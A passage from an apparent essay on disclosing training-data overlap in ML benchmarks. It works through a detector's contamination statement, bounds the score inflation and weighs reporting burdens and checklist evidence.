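| Checks | We compared dataset names and versions, searched all 38 datasets for exact and near copies, and read every match |
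| Overlap found | 140 test prompts (7%), 96 of them with labels |
| Score on all prompts | 91.2% (1,824 of 2,000) |
| Score on the clean subset | 90.8% (1,689 of 1,860) |
| Still unknown | Whether the base model's training text includes the other 1,860 prompts |

Readers can use the statement to calculate an upper limit on the inflation, which the 0.4-point gap between the two scores doesn't measure. The detector got 135 of the matched prompts right. If all 135 correct answers were due to the known overlap, and the overlap helped with no other prompts, the inflation would be 135/2,000, or 6.75 points. Even with that much inflation, the detector would still be ahead of a rival that scored 83% on the full test.

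Such statements could burden small teams, since some parts take work, especially searching dozens of datasets for near copies. *REFORMS* acknowledges that some of its items may be hard to report for particular studies. The effort should therefore depend on the claim. Every team can name its components, copy the makers' lists and write "unknown" where there is no list. A search makes sense when the main result depends on the test data being new, and retraining makes sense only when the overlap is large enough to change the conclusion. Makers can save each team from having to reconstruct a list by publishing a searchable one.

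The other objection, that disclosure punishes openness, is harder to answer. A team that reports 140 matches gives reviewers something specific to criticize, while a team that chose an encoder with secret training data can simply write "unknown". MTEB's first filter shows that this can happen even when the rule makers want more disclosure. Reviewers can reduce the problem by treating a result with known overlap and a clean-subset score as stronger evidence than a result with unknown overlap. They should also accept "unknown" from a small team that had no better component, as long as the team limits its claim accordingly.

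A requirement may not change much by itself. Coakley and colleagues compared trends in the reporting of seven kinds of information before and after five conferences introduced checklists or reporting guidelines. Reporting improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, about what chance would produce. Only descriptions of computer hardware became common more quickly at all five conferences. One of the five hadn't asked about hardware, so the checklists can't explain the whole change. The hardware result is therefore only limited evidence that simple factual questions, such as "Which encoder did you use, and what was it trained on?", work best.
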